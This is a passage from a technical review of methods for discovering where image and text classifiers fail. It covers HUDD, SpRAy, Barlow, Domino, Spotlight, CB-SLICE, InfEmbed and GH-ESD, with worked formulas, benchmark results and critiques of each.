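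The program next groups the images by hierarchical clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges two clusters until only one is left. HUDD uses Ward linkage, which means it always chooses the merger that adds least to the spread within clusters. In the example, it joins A with B and C with D, then merges the two pairs. These mergers form a tree that the program can cut at any level, from one cluster per image to a single cluster containing every image.

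To decide where to cut, the program calculates a weighted average of the distances within clusters:

$$W = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{|C_j|}{n}\,\bar{d}_j$$

Here $k$ is the number of clusters, $|C_j|$ is the number of images in cluster $j$, $n$ is the total number of images, and $\bar{d}_j$ is the average distance between two images in cluster $j$. With the example's original distances, and counting $\bar{d}_j$ as zero for a cluster with one image, $W$ is 0.67 for one cluster, 0.07 for two, 0.02 for three and 0 for four. Almost all of the drop comes from going from one cluster to two, so two is the natural choice. HUDD finds this bend in the curve automatically, repeats the process for every layer, and keeps the layer with the lowest $W$. Because the formula divides by $k$, this tends to favor layers with more clusters as well as layers whose clusters contain similar images.

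This takes time because the number of distances grows with the square of the number of errors. The gaze network's 5,371 errors, for example, form 14.4 million pairs, each with its own distance. Clustering took between 40 minutes and 14 hours per network, so Fahmy and colleagues suggest running it overnight.

### What HUDD found in six networks

Four of the six networks process simulated images for monitoring drivers, and the other two process real photographs. The last column of the table gives the share of errors an engineer would look at if they opened five images from each cluster.

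| What the network recognises | Errors | Clusters | Share of errors to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% |
| Positions of facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% |
| Whether a person wears glasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% |

The landmark network has so many clusters because Fahmy and colleagues grouped its errors separately for seven parts of the face, such as the mouth and the left eye, with about ten clusters for each. For the gaze network, 80 images represent 5,371. This reduces the work of inspection only if five images per cluster are enough to recognise the cause, and a later user study by the same group supported that assumption.

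A low inspection rate would be worthless if the clusters were arbitrary. Fahmy and colleagues could check this for the simulated images because the simulator records the settings behind each one, such as head angle, eyelid opening and light. For each cluster they calculated how much less a setting varied inside the cluster than across all the errors:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance in the cluster}}{\text{variance across all errors}}$$

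Every cluster had a positive reduction in at least one setting. This is weak evidence, since even a small random set of images will probably vary less than average in one of a dozen settings. A reduction of at least 50% is harder to get by chance. All the gaze and head-pose clusters reached 50% in at least one setting, as did 96% of the landmark clusters and 57% of the clusters for open and closed eyes.

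They then checked whether the shared setting could plausibly have caused the errors. They had listed dangerous values in advance, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes or a head turned fully to one side. A cluster passed if one of the listed settings varied at most half as much as usual within it and averaged close to a dangerous value. By this test, 13 of 15 gaze clusters had a plausible cause (87%), as did 8 of 14 for open and closed eyes (57%) and 15 of 17 for head pose (88%). Elsewhere they report 16 gaze clusters and don't explain the difference. They had to leave out the landmark network because too many things could affect where a landmark appears.

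The test is lenient in that half of all possible angles count as near a border. Each gaze class covers 45 degrees, and an average angle counted as near a border if it was within a quarter of that range, or 11.25 degrees. A cluster that merely gathered similar gaze angles would have had an even chance of passing, whatever had caused its errors.

On the other hand, the clusters that failed the test often made sense to a person. Two head-pose clusters consisted of faces with visible white teeth, which stand out in a grey picture. The network had learned from six simulated faces and was tested on a seventh, and none of its training images showed teeth. The list of dangerous settings didn't include teeth either. Similarly, some of the clusters for open and closed eyes contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator has no setting for. An engineer would want a search to reveal causes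 like these, so 57% probably understates how useful those clusters were.

For the gaze network, some clusters contained the straight-ahead eyes, borderline angles and unlikely face positions described earlier. Others contained closed eyes, abnormally wide-open eyes, and pupils partly hidden by an eyelid.

### Why a cluster may not be a failing group

SpRAy clusters heatmaps in which the model used similar evidence. It does not check whether the model's answers were right, so a cluster does not necessarily have low accuracy. The horse classifier was very accurate on its test set, and the tagged pictures were probably among the easiest for it, so the two tag clusters would not count as failing groups on that data. The failures come later, when the model is given horses without tags or tagged pictures of something else.

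HUDD avoids this problem by clustering only errors. But every cluster then has an error rate of 100%, so the engineer can't use that rate to judge how often the network fails on images of that kind.

HUDD could produce the same cluster of errors whether the network does worse or better than average on that kind of image. The gaze network made 5,371 errors on 132,630 test images, an error rate of 4.0%. Suppose 300 of those errors form a cluster of half-closed eyes. If 3,000 of the test images show half-closed eyes, the error rate for them is 10%, and the engineer has found an unreliable region. If 10,000 do, the rate is 3%, which is better than the network's average.

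The engineer therefore has to count the correct answers that share the property. This is easy with simulated images, because the settings are recorded. With real images, a person or another program has to search 127,000 correct answers for half-closed eyes. With SpRAy, by contrast, an engineer can work out each cluster's error rate immediately if the images have labels, but a low rate doesn't mean the model has a sound reason for its answers, as the horses show. It makes sense to use both methods, counting how often the properties found by HUDD occur among correct answers and judging whether the reasons found by SpRAy are sound.

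### A comparison of clustering methods

HUDD's developers could have chosen many other methods at each step. Attaoui and colleagues, whose team included them, later ran the comparison of 99 procedures described in the previous section. They blurred and darkened test images, drew masks and sunglasses on drivers' faces, covered faces with a hand, and put objects such as a washing machine on a car's back seat. They altered only images that the network had classified correctly, so that they could be confident the change had caused the error.

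The evaluation measured the clusters' purity and the procedures' coverage of the causes. The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause, so a cluster of 20 images with 18 blurred ones has a purity of 90%. A procedure covers a cause if that cause accounts for the majority of at least one cluster, on the assumption that an engineer would then notice it. The best procedures had an average purity of 94.3% and covered 96.7% of the causes. They also worked well when a cause accounted for less than 10% of the failing images.

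The top procedure used features from a separate pretrained network instead of heatmaps. It reduced each image's features to two numbers with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then grouped the images with DBSCAN. DBSCAN finds dense areas by linking each point that has enough neighbours within a chosen distance to those neighbours. It leaves out isolated points as noise.

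This matters because some errors don't share a cause with any others. If we add a fifth picture to the example, with shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, most of its relevance falls on the background. Its nearest neighbour is C, at a distance of 0.57. If the program has to make two clusters, Ward linkage puts the new picture with C and D, and an engineer who opens that cluster will find one picture that doesn't fit. DBSCAN with a distance limit of 0.2 would keep the two pairs and leave the fifth picture out. With thousands of errors, the choice of method can affect whether five images from a cluster look alike.

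The 99 did not include HUDD's own combination of heatmaps and hierarchical clustering, so the lower scores for heatmaps come from pairing them with other clustering methods. Attaoui and colleagues dropped hierarchical clustering after a trial on the head-pose network, where its clusters were less compact and less clearly separated than those of the methods they kept. The trial is weak evidence against HUDD's original design because it covered only one network. DBSCAN or a similar method is probably the better default for a new project.

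### Brain scans and a shortcut in every image

Clustering is poorly suited to finding the kind of shortcut reported in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using brain scans. Researchers usually prepare such scans with skull-stripping software, which removes everything except the brain and leaves a sharp artificial edge against the black background.

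The team used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They prepared eight versions of the scans, with or without the skull, and either in greyscale or converted to black and white at one of three thresholds. For each version, they trained the same network design up to 30 times with different data splits and starting values.

With the skull removed, the networks averaged 81.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% when it was left in. Reducing the stripped scans to black and white removes the contrast between grey and white matter, where some signs of the disease appear. Accuracy still stayed between 78.1% and 81.6%, so it evidently didn't depend on that contrast. The networks' heatmaps were brightest along the edge of the brain, and they looked similar whether the stripped scans were grey or black and white.

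Tinauer and colleagues call this shortcut learning, which is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume in diagnosis, so the outline contains real medical information. Their results on scans from two Austrian studies are stronger evidence. On those scans, the networks trained on stripped scans scored 72.9% and those trained on unstripped scans scored 72.3%, so skull-stripping lost nearly all of its advantage. Two of the stripped black-and-white versions fell to 58.5% and 52.2%, not far from guessing. Skull-stripping had also introduced a systematic difference in measured brain size between the Austrian scans and the original collection, which may explain the drop.

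The researchers suspected skull-stripping before they began, and they tested this by preparing the scans in different ways. They also ran SpRAy on the heatmaps as a supporting analysis. Clustering one network's heatmaps probably could not have exposed the problem by itself, because SpRAy separates decisions that use different evidence and every scan here had the artificial edge. The horse tags formed their own clusters because most horse pictures had no tag. When a shortcut may be present in every image, an engineer needs to compare models or versions of the data, as Tinauer and colleagues did.

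### The 2026 reproduction of SpRAy

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender reported a much less encouraging test of SpRAy. They wanted to use it to label every image with the value of a known shortcut, since many methods for correcting a model need these labels. This is also a good test of the search, because they knew which groups SpRAy should find.

They used five datasets, each with two classes and one shortcut. In the simplest, Squares, the network has to classify a small red square in an artificial image as bright or dark, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Two datasets contain photographs of celebrities. One is the smile dataset from the previous section, where the shortcut is how bold the watermark is. In the other, the network has to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender. The fourth is the earlier tissue dataset, where the shortcut is the colour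 cast of the hospital's images. The last contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which egg cells mature. The network has to distinguish an early stage from a later one by the layers of cells, but later follicles are usually also larger, so size can be a shortcut.

Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of the two classes and the two shortcut values. Delzer and Bender made two 1,000-image versions of every dataset except the follicles. In the symmetric version, the groups have 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, so each class has a minority of 10 images without its usual shortcut value. In the asymmetric version, the groups have 250, 250, 490 and 10 images, so only one class has such a minority.

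For each group, the table gives the percentage of the images SpRAy assigned to it that belonged there. The percentages are in the same order as the group sizes.

| Dataset | Group sizes | Correct labels in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | 100% / 100% / 81.8% / 99.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | 99.2% / 98.4% / 99.8% / 100% |
| Smiles, symmetric | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | 99.1% / 20.0% / 58.3% / 99.4% |
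| Smiles, asymmetric | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | No usable labels |
| Blond hair, both versions | As above | No usable labels |
| Tissue, symmetric | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | None / none / 72.7% / 99.6% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | 71.3% / 64.5% / 99.8% / 81.8% |
| Follicles | Uneven, as collected | 87.3% / 76.1% / 63.4% / 96.5% |

The labels were reliably good only for Squares. The high percentages for large groups in the other datasets mean little, because in a class with 490 images of one kind and 10 of the other, putting every image in the large group would be right 98% of the time. The results for small groups are more informative. In the symmetric smiles dataset, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there.

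Small groups only partly explain SpRAy's errors. In the asymmetric tissue dataset, 250 healthy images came from each of the two hospitals, yet SpRAy labelled them correctly only 71.3% and 64.5% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Delzer and Bender think the type of shortcut matters a great deal. Background brightness is simple and easy to see, a colour cast can be subtle, and gender combines many features, such as hair, make-up and chin shape.

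The watermark result surprised them because SpRAy's best-known success was finding a copyright tag. But about a fifth of the horse pictures had that tag, and the rest had none. In the smiles dataset, every picture has a watermark, which varies continuously from faint to bold, and only 2% of each class in the symmetric version breaks the pattern. This test is harder than the original, but it is fair for edge cases, which are often this rare.

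Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering methods on SpRAy's coordinates, including DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering, and almost never got usable groups, though DBSCAN occasionally produced acceptable ones. They suspect the groups differed too much in size for these methods. So they drew two-dimensional maps of the coordinates with t-SNE and UMAP and marked the clusters by hand. The t-SNE maps showed a smoother transition between groups, with less obvious borders. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but tended to break the large group into several pieces, which someone who didn't know the right number of groups might mistake for separate causes. They got the best results by looking at several maps together.

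The choice of layer had the largest effect. For Squares, a layer in the middle of the network separated bright backgrounds from dark ones more clearly than a layer near the output did, while the other datasets usually worked best near the output. The appearance of the heatmaps was an unreliable guide to the quality of the clusters. On the celebrity photographs, heatmaps that made sense to a person often led to poor clusters, and on Squares, worse-looking heatmaps often led to excellent clusters. Good clusters seemed to depend on heatmaps being consistent within a group and different between groups.

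Delzer and Bender could recognise a good setting because they knew what the shortcut was. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have reached the same results, and anyone searching for unknown failures lacks it. HUDD's automatic choice of layer doesn't fully solve this problem, because it favours layers that produce tight clusters, and heatmaps can cluster tightly around any property they share.

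In Delzer and Bender's experiments, SpRAy several times grouped images by a feature other than the one they were looking for. In the tissue dataset, it picked out images partly covered by a black bar, which stood out more than the colour cast. In the blond-hair dataset, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had to count these clusters as failures because they needed labels for the colour cast and for gender, but the clusters would have been useful leads for an engineer with no particular shortcut in mind. In the symmetric tissue dataset, the black bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so the network could have learned to treat it as a sign of health. The study didn't test this, but an engineer could by adding the bar to images of cancerous tissue and checking whether the network starts to classify them as healthy.

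## Finding failing groups through concepts, features and training data

Heatmap clusters come without descriptions, so an engineer has to look at the images in each cluster, guess what they have in common, and test the guess. Several other methods provide information about each group they find, such as a rule about a visible feature, a caption, a list of concepts, or the training examples that contributed to the errors. This saves work, but researchers disagree about how much to trust a description that comes from a different model than the one being examined.

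### Barlow: rules about visible features

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, a method that explains failures with short rules, such as "errors are more common on purses without a buckle". Its features come from a second network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the image. This training makes the network rely less than an ordinary one on faint patterns that people don't notice, and more on visible ones, so people find its features easier to recognise.

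To show what a feature responds to, Barlow displays the images that activate it most, heatmaps of those images, and copies altered to strengthen the feature. The heatmaps for one feature were brightest over a monkey's body in one picture, the tail in another and the face in a third. The altered copies exaggerated the limbs and tail, suggesting that the feature responds to those. In a study with 312 online workers, most workers found the displays useless for fewer than 1% of 1,200 features.

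The engineer then picks a class, and the program marks each of its images as a success or a failure. It keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about failure and fits a decision tree with at most three levels. Each branching point asks whether one feature is above or below a certain value, and each leaf collects the images that gave the same answers. Two quantities describe a leaf:

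$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{errors in the leaf}}{\text{images in the leaf}}, \qquad \text{error coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in the leaf}}{\text{all errors in the class}}$$

In their experiments, Singla and colleagues accepted a leaf if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the class average and its coverage was above 20%. Without the second threshold, a leaf with only two images, both misclassified, would qualify.

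They applied this to a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A single split on the buckle feature gave this result for purses. The percentages are theirs, and the counts are estimates based on the usual 1,300 images per class.

| | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 30.9% | 100% |
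| Weak buckle feature | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Strong buckle feature | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 35.9% |

The leaf with the weak buckle feature passes both thresholds, the first by less than a point. Unlike a HUDD cluster, it also contains about 358 purses that the classifier got right, so its error rate is evidence of how often the classifier fails on purses of this kind.

To study false positives, an engineer can also start from the images that the model assigned to a particular class. When the classifier predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time where the dog-collar feature was weak.

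With one split, 59.6% of the 1,000 classes had a leaf that passed both thresholds, and with three levels, 90.0% did. Some of these leaves probably reflect chance patterns, because the program picks the best split from well over a thousand features. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so Singla and colleagues also searched the training images. An engineer would therefore need to measure the error rates again on new images.

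Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft tried the method. All could describe the features for at least one of the two classes they examined, and ten could for both. One participant noticed that a feature important for "seat belt" looked like a hair detector. The most popular remedy was to collect more data.

The rules describe the images, but the examined model may use different features. Purses without buckles may also be softer, or photographed differently, and Barlow can't show which of these properties caused the errors. An engineer could remove the buckle from some pictures and see whether the model's prediction changes.

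### Domino and Spotlight: searching an embedding

Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to write captions for the groups it finds. It needs only the examined model's outputs, labelled images, and a separate model such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. A photograph of a snowy street and the phrase "a snowy street" should have similar embeddings.

Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of overlapping groups and adjusts them to maximise

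$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_j$ is group $j$, $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the examined model's answer. If $\gamma$ is 0, images with similar CLIP embeddings form a group regardless of the model's answers. A larger $\gamma$ favours groups whose members also have the same label and the same answer, such as cars that the model missed.

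To write a caption, the program subtracts the average embedding of the class from the average embedding of the group, which removes what the whole class has in common. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with an average of (0.6, 0.5) for the group and (0.6, 0.1) for all cars. The difference is (0, 0.4). The phrase "a car", at (1, 0), would score $0 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0$, while "the inside of a car", at (0.6, 0.8), would score 0.32.

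In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues used a standard classifier to detect cars. Its AUC was 0.998, and it made 155 errors, which are hard to interpret as a list. Domino's groups included car interiors, vintage trucks, racing cars, police vehicles and one whose images seemed to have nothing in common.

They also tested Domino on 1,235 pairs of a dataset and a model, each with a known failing group. They had made some groups rare in the training data, given others many wrong labels, and made others break a correlation that the model had learned. For instance, they trained a necktie detector on photographs in which people with neckties usually wore glasses. The detector correctly classified 99.1% of people without neckties, but only about half of the ones who wore glasses. The top ten images in one of the groups Domino found all showed people with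 glasses and no necktie.

Overall, Domino found only 36% of the failing groups that the researchers had planted, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found. On ordinary photographs, it ranked the right name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the cause of the failure.

d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, instead searched the last layer of the examined model itself. Their program gives each input a weight

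$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the input's activations in that layer and $\mu$ is the centre of the spotlight. An input at the centre has a weight of 1, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls to 0 with distance. The program moves the centre and changes the width until the weighted average loss is as high as possible. The total weight has to stay above a minimum, usually 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, so that the spotlight can't shrink onto a few outliers. Each search took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

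In a set of 20,000 Amazon reviews, the first group Spotlight found was reviews in Spanish, which a classifier trained on English sentences consistently rated as negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would have hidden this group, because almost all the reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled. Spotlight doesn't describe the groups it finds, so the team identified the Spanish group from the words that were unusually common in it.

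Spotlight may miss a failure that the examined model's last layer doesn't represent. D’Eon and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises birds by their backgrounds. Its last layer would mostly represent backgrounds, so a spotlight could do little to separate one kind of bird from another.

### CB-SLICE: groups named by the model's own concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list, such as "medium size" or "water background", is present. It then predicts the class from those estimates alone. A wrong prediction therefore means that either a concept estimate was wrong or the model predicted the wrong class from correct estimates. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to search for failing groups.

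The program takes the errors on held-out images and looks for the concepts that most affect the model's answers. It sets one concept at a time to 0 (absent) and to 1 (present), and measures how far the class probabilities move:

$$T_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\,D(\hat{y}_{c_i=0} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\,D(\hat{y}_{c_i=1} \,\Vert\, \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's estimate for concept $i$, $\hat{y}$ is the original class probabilities, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a model gives a landbird an 80% chance of being a waterbird and a 60% chance of being medium-sized. If setting "medium size" to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 30%, the divergence is 0.58. If setting it to present raises the probability to 90%, the divergence is 0.04. The score is then $0.4 \times 0.58 + 0.6 \times 0.04 \approx 0.26$.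 The program averages these scores over the errors in each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

This score can understate the importance of a concept that the model gets confidently wrong. For example, if the model were 99% sure of the wrong size, the 0.58 would have a weight of only 0.01.

The program then clusters the errors with a mixture model, using the concept estimates instead of CLIP embeddings. Two extra terms favour groups whose members share both their true concepts and the model's estimates of them. To name a group, the program again changes each concept and measures how much this alters the images' probability of belonging to the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords.

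Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four benchmarks, each with two known failing groups. In Waterbirds, the groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the model predicts a person's sex, and the groups are blond men and heavily made-up women. In MetaShift, the groups are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. It tends to fail on pairs of ones that aren't red, because 90% of the pairs of ones were red, and on pairs of twos, because they were rare.

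In the table, the first number is precision at 10, the share of a discovered group's ten most typical images that belong to the known group. The second is the same share for the whole discovered group. GEORGE clusters the examined model's activations within each class, and HiBug2 searches combinations of descriptive tags. The team applied all the methods to the same concept bottleneck models, whose two parts it had trained one after the other.

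| Benchmark | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

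CB-SLICE had the highest precision in every comparison except on MetaShift, where GEORGE matched it. With both parts of the model trained together, CB-SLICE's precision ranged from 0.83 to 1.00.

The comparison favours CB-SLICE in two ways. CB-SLICE groups only the errors, among which the known failing groups are already common, while methods such as Domino also have to handle correct answers. The concept list also always included the planted cause, such as the background or the colour red. The results show that CB-SLICE can pick the right cause from a list, but it couldn't have named a cause missing from that list.

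An engineer can still learn something new from the keywords. In one Waterbirds group of landbirds on water, they showed that the model had wrongly judged the birds to be medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds, so size was misleading as well as the background. The background alone did not explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In other groups, every keyword concept was correct and the model still gave the wrong answer. This usually meant that the combination of concepts was rare in training, as with blond men without a big nose, who made up about 1.5% of the men. The natural remedy would be to add more examples of that combination, whereas the size error calls for better recognition of size.

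### Influence embeddings: groups that point to training data

Wang and colleagues' method, InfEmbed, groups test inputs by how the training examples influenced them. Comparing these influences directly would require one number per training example for every test image, so the program compresses them into an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers:

$$\mu(z) = \lambda^{-1/2} M^{\mathsf T} \nabla_\theta L(z), \qquad I(z', z) \approx \mu(z') \cdot \mu(z)$$

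$M$ and $\lambda$ come from an approximation of the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1} \approx M\lambda^{-1}M^{\mathsf T}$. If a misclassified image has the embedding (2, 1) and a training image has (−1.5, 0.5), the influence is $-3 + 0.5 = -2.5$, so the training image contributed to the error.

The program groups the embeddings with K-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. An engineer who doesn't know how many clusters to choose can set a rule instead, such as at most 40% accuracy and at least 25 images. The program keeps splitting the clusters until it finds groups that satisfy the rule or the clusters become too small. For each group, it adds up the members' embeddings and finds the training examples with the most negative influence on the total. Wang and colleagues call these examples the group's opponents.

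If the program uses only the parameters of the last layer, the similarity between two inputs is

$$(y-p)^{\mathsf T}(y'-p')\; x^{\mathsf T}x'$$

where $x$ is the last layer's input, $y$ is the label written as a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and $p$ is the predicted probabilities. If a model with two classes gives the true class only 10%, $y-p$ is (0.9, −0.9). For two such errors on the same class, the first product is 1.62, and for errors in opposite directions it is −1.62. Errors with the same confusion therefore tend to form a group without a setting like Domino's $\gamma$. For an answer that is 99% confident and correct, $y-p$ is only (0.01, −0.01), so confident correct answers end up far from the errors.

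As a result, the groups can consist almost entirely of errors. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics with 93% accuracy. Nine of InfEmbed's groups had a combined accuracy of 3% and contained about 92% of the classifier's 475 errors. One consisted of 45 business articles that the classifier labelled "world", possibly because they mentioned countries. As with HUDD, the engineer still has to count the correctly classified articles that share this property. Another group, with 139 articles, seems to have wrong labels. Many of its "science and technology" articles are about technology companies, and the classifier labelled most of them "business".

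On the 1,235 models that Eyuboglu and colleagues created, InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and cause. The largest gain was for rare groups in ordinary photographs, where InfEmbed's precision at 10 was 0.65 and Domino's was 0.40. Domino did better on wrong labels in recordings of brain activity, with 0.90 to InfEmbed's 0.81.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces a different test, SpotCheck, which uses artificial pictures of shapes. Because the researchers control every property of the pictures, they know all of a model's failing groups and can also count false discoveries. In Wang and colleagues' version of this test, InfEmbed found 91% of the failing groups, compared with 85% for the next-best method. But 15% of the groups InfEmbed reported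 were false, the highest rate of the five methods.

The opponents are InfEmbed's most distinctive output. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or blur to every training X-ray of one age group, but left the test X-rays unchanged. In all three cases, InfEmbed's worst group consisted of test images from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents were the altered training images. Training images of the right class should normally help, so finding them among the most harmful strongly suggests that something is wrong with them. In an ImageNet experiment, InfEmbed put vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same group. The group's opponents all contained a clock hand, which the network apparently confused with a thin snake. In both experiments, a person still had to look at the opponents and work out which feature mattered.

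### Can a separate model explain the failure?

Konforti and colleagues object to captions from a separate model because that model plays no part in the examined model's decision. A caption can describe the pictures well even if the examined model relied on something else, and it can reproduce the separate model's biases. In their example, their classifier misclassified a group of women's faces. Domino's best phrases for the group included "man", and another captioning method, Bias-to-Text, suggested "native". Eyuboglu and colleagues had themselves warned that embeddings trained on pictures and text from the web may reflect social biases.

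Separate models still have advantages for finding groups. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, embeddings from separate models gave nearly 15 points higher precision than the examined model's own activations. The gap was much smaller when the examined model had learned a misleading correlation, probably because a model that relies on a feature also represents it. A model that fails on rare objects may not represent what makes them different, and a separate model can supply that information.

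Plumb and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage depends on the kind of image. They compared Domino and Barlow, which use separate models, with Spotlight and their own PlaneSpot, which use the model being examined. On artificial shapes, PlaneSpot found 88% of the failing groups, Spotlight 79%, Domino 64% and Barlow 43%. On photographs, under a more lenient test, PlaneSpot found 48%, Domino 38%, Spotlight 14% and Barlow 9%. Domino did better than Spotlight on photographs partly because it uses CLIP, which learned from photographs and probably handles them better than drawings of shapes. An engineer with sonar images or circuit-board scans therefore has reason to be cautious about a general-purpose image-text model.

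*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such groups help people reach correct conclusions. Fifteen computer-science students looked at groups of 20 images and described where they thought an object detector did badly. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if the accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random collections of errors.

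Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. Plumb and colleagues show how this can happen with the example of a model that is correct on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A search that returns only the other 10% produces a coherent group and gives the impression that the model always fails on such pictures. People also often disagreed, and all three who looked at a group gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

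CB-SLICE avoids separate captions only if developers deploy the concept bottleneck model itself. If they train it as a stand-in for an ordinary network, the keywords explain the stand-in, and the same objection applies. CB-SLICE also needs concept labels, and few industrial datasets could match the 112 labels for parts of birds in Waterbirds. Developers can generate labels automatically, as Konforti and colleagues did for MetaShift, but this usually requires another language or image-text model.

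How much this matters depends on what the engineer intends to do. An engineer who wants to collect more pictures of car interiors, or send them to a person for review, only needs to know that the model does badly on car interiors. New images can confirm this regardless of who wrote the caption. To remove a shortcut, the engineer has to know what the model relied on. A caption can only suggest a candidate, which the engineer can test by changing that property in the image. CB-SLICE can make such a change inside the model, which is its strongest advantage over captioning.

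### GH-ESD: testing descriptions of detection errors

Object detectors need a different approach because one photograph may contain a bicycle that the detector found and another that it missed. Marking the whole photograph as an error mixes the two. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines each object or mistaken region separately. It also starts from descriptions instead of clusters, because relations such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person" are hard to express as a set of tags.

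A language model first lists conditions that are likely to make the task difficult, such as "bicycle at night". An image-text model also describes a sample of regions, and the language model turns recurring patterns in its captions into further descriptions. The image-text model then answers whether each description fits each region, and the program converts its preference for "yes" over "no" into a score:

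$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the raw values the model gives to the two answers. If they are 2 and 0, the score is 0.88.

If a description identifies a real cause of failure, errors should become more frequent as the score rises. The program ignores scores of 0.5 or less, sorts the remaining regions by score, and fits a straight line to the errors in each successive stretch. It keeps the description if the steepest slope is above 0.2. For example, if the error rate rises from 30% at a score of 0.6 to 45% at 0.9, the slope is $0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5$, and the description passes. "Very distant cars" failed this test because the errors didn't rise consistently with the score.

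Using the steepest slope makes the test fairly easy to pass by chance, because a stretch can contain as few as five regions. A rank correlation with a significance test seems safer. Zhang and colleagues found that it did about as well, and its results held when they corrected for the number of descriptions.

Three computer-vision researchers defined 21 failing groups for their benchmark from the errors of four detectors. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these groups and to 21 more for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. On the detection groups, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD proposed 102 groups, and a language model judged 74% of them relevant to a known group. HiBug2 proposed 3,666, of which 36% were relevant, so an engineer using it would have to read far more and would learn less.

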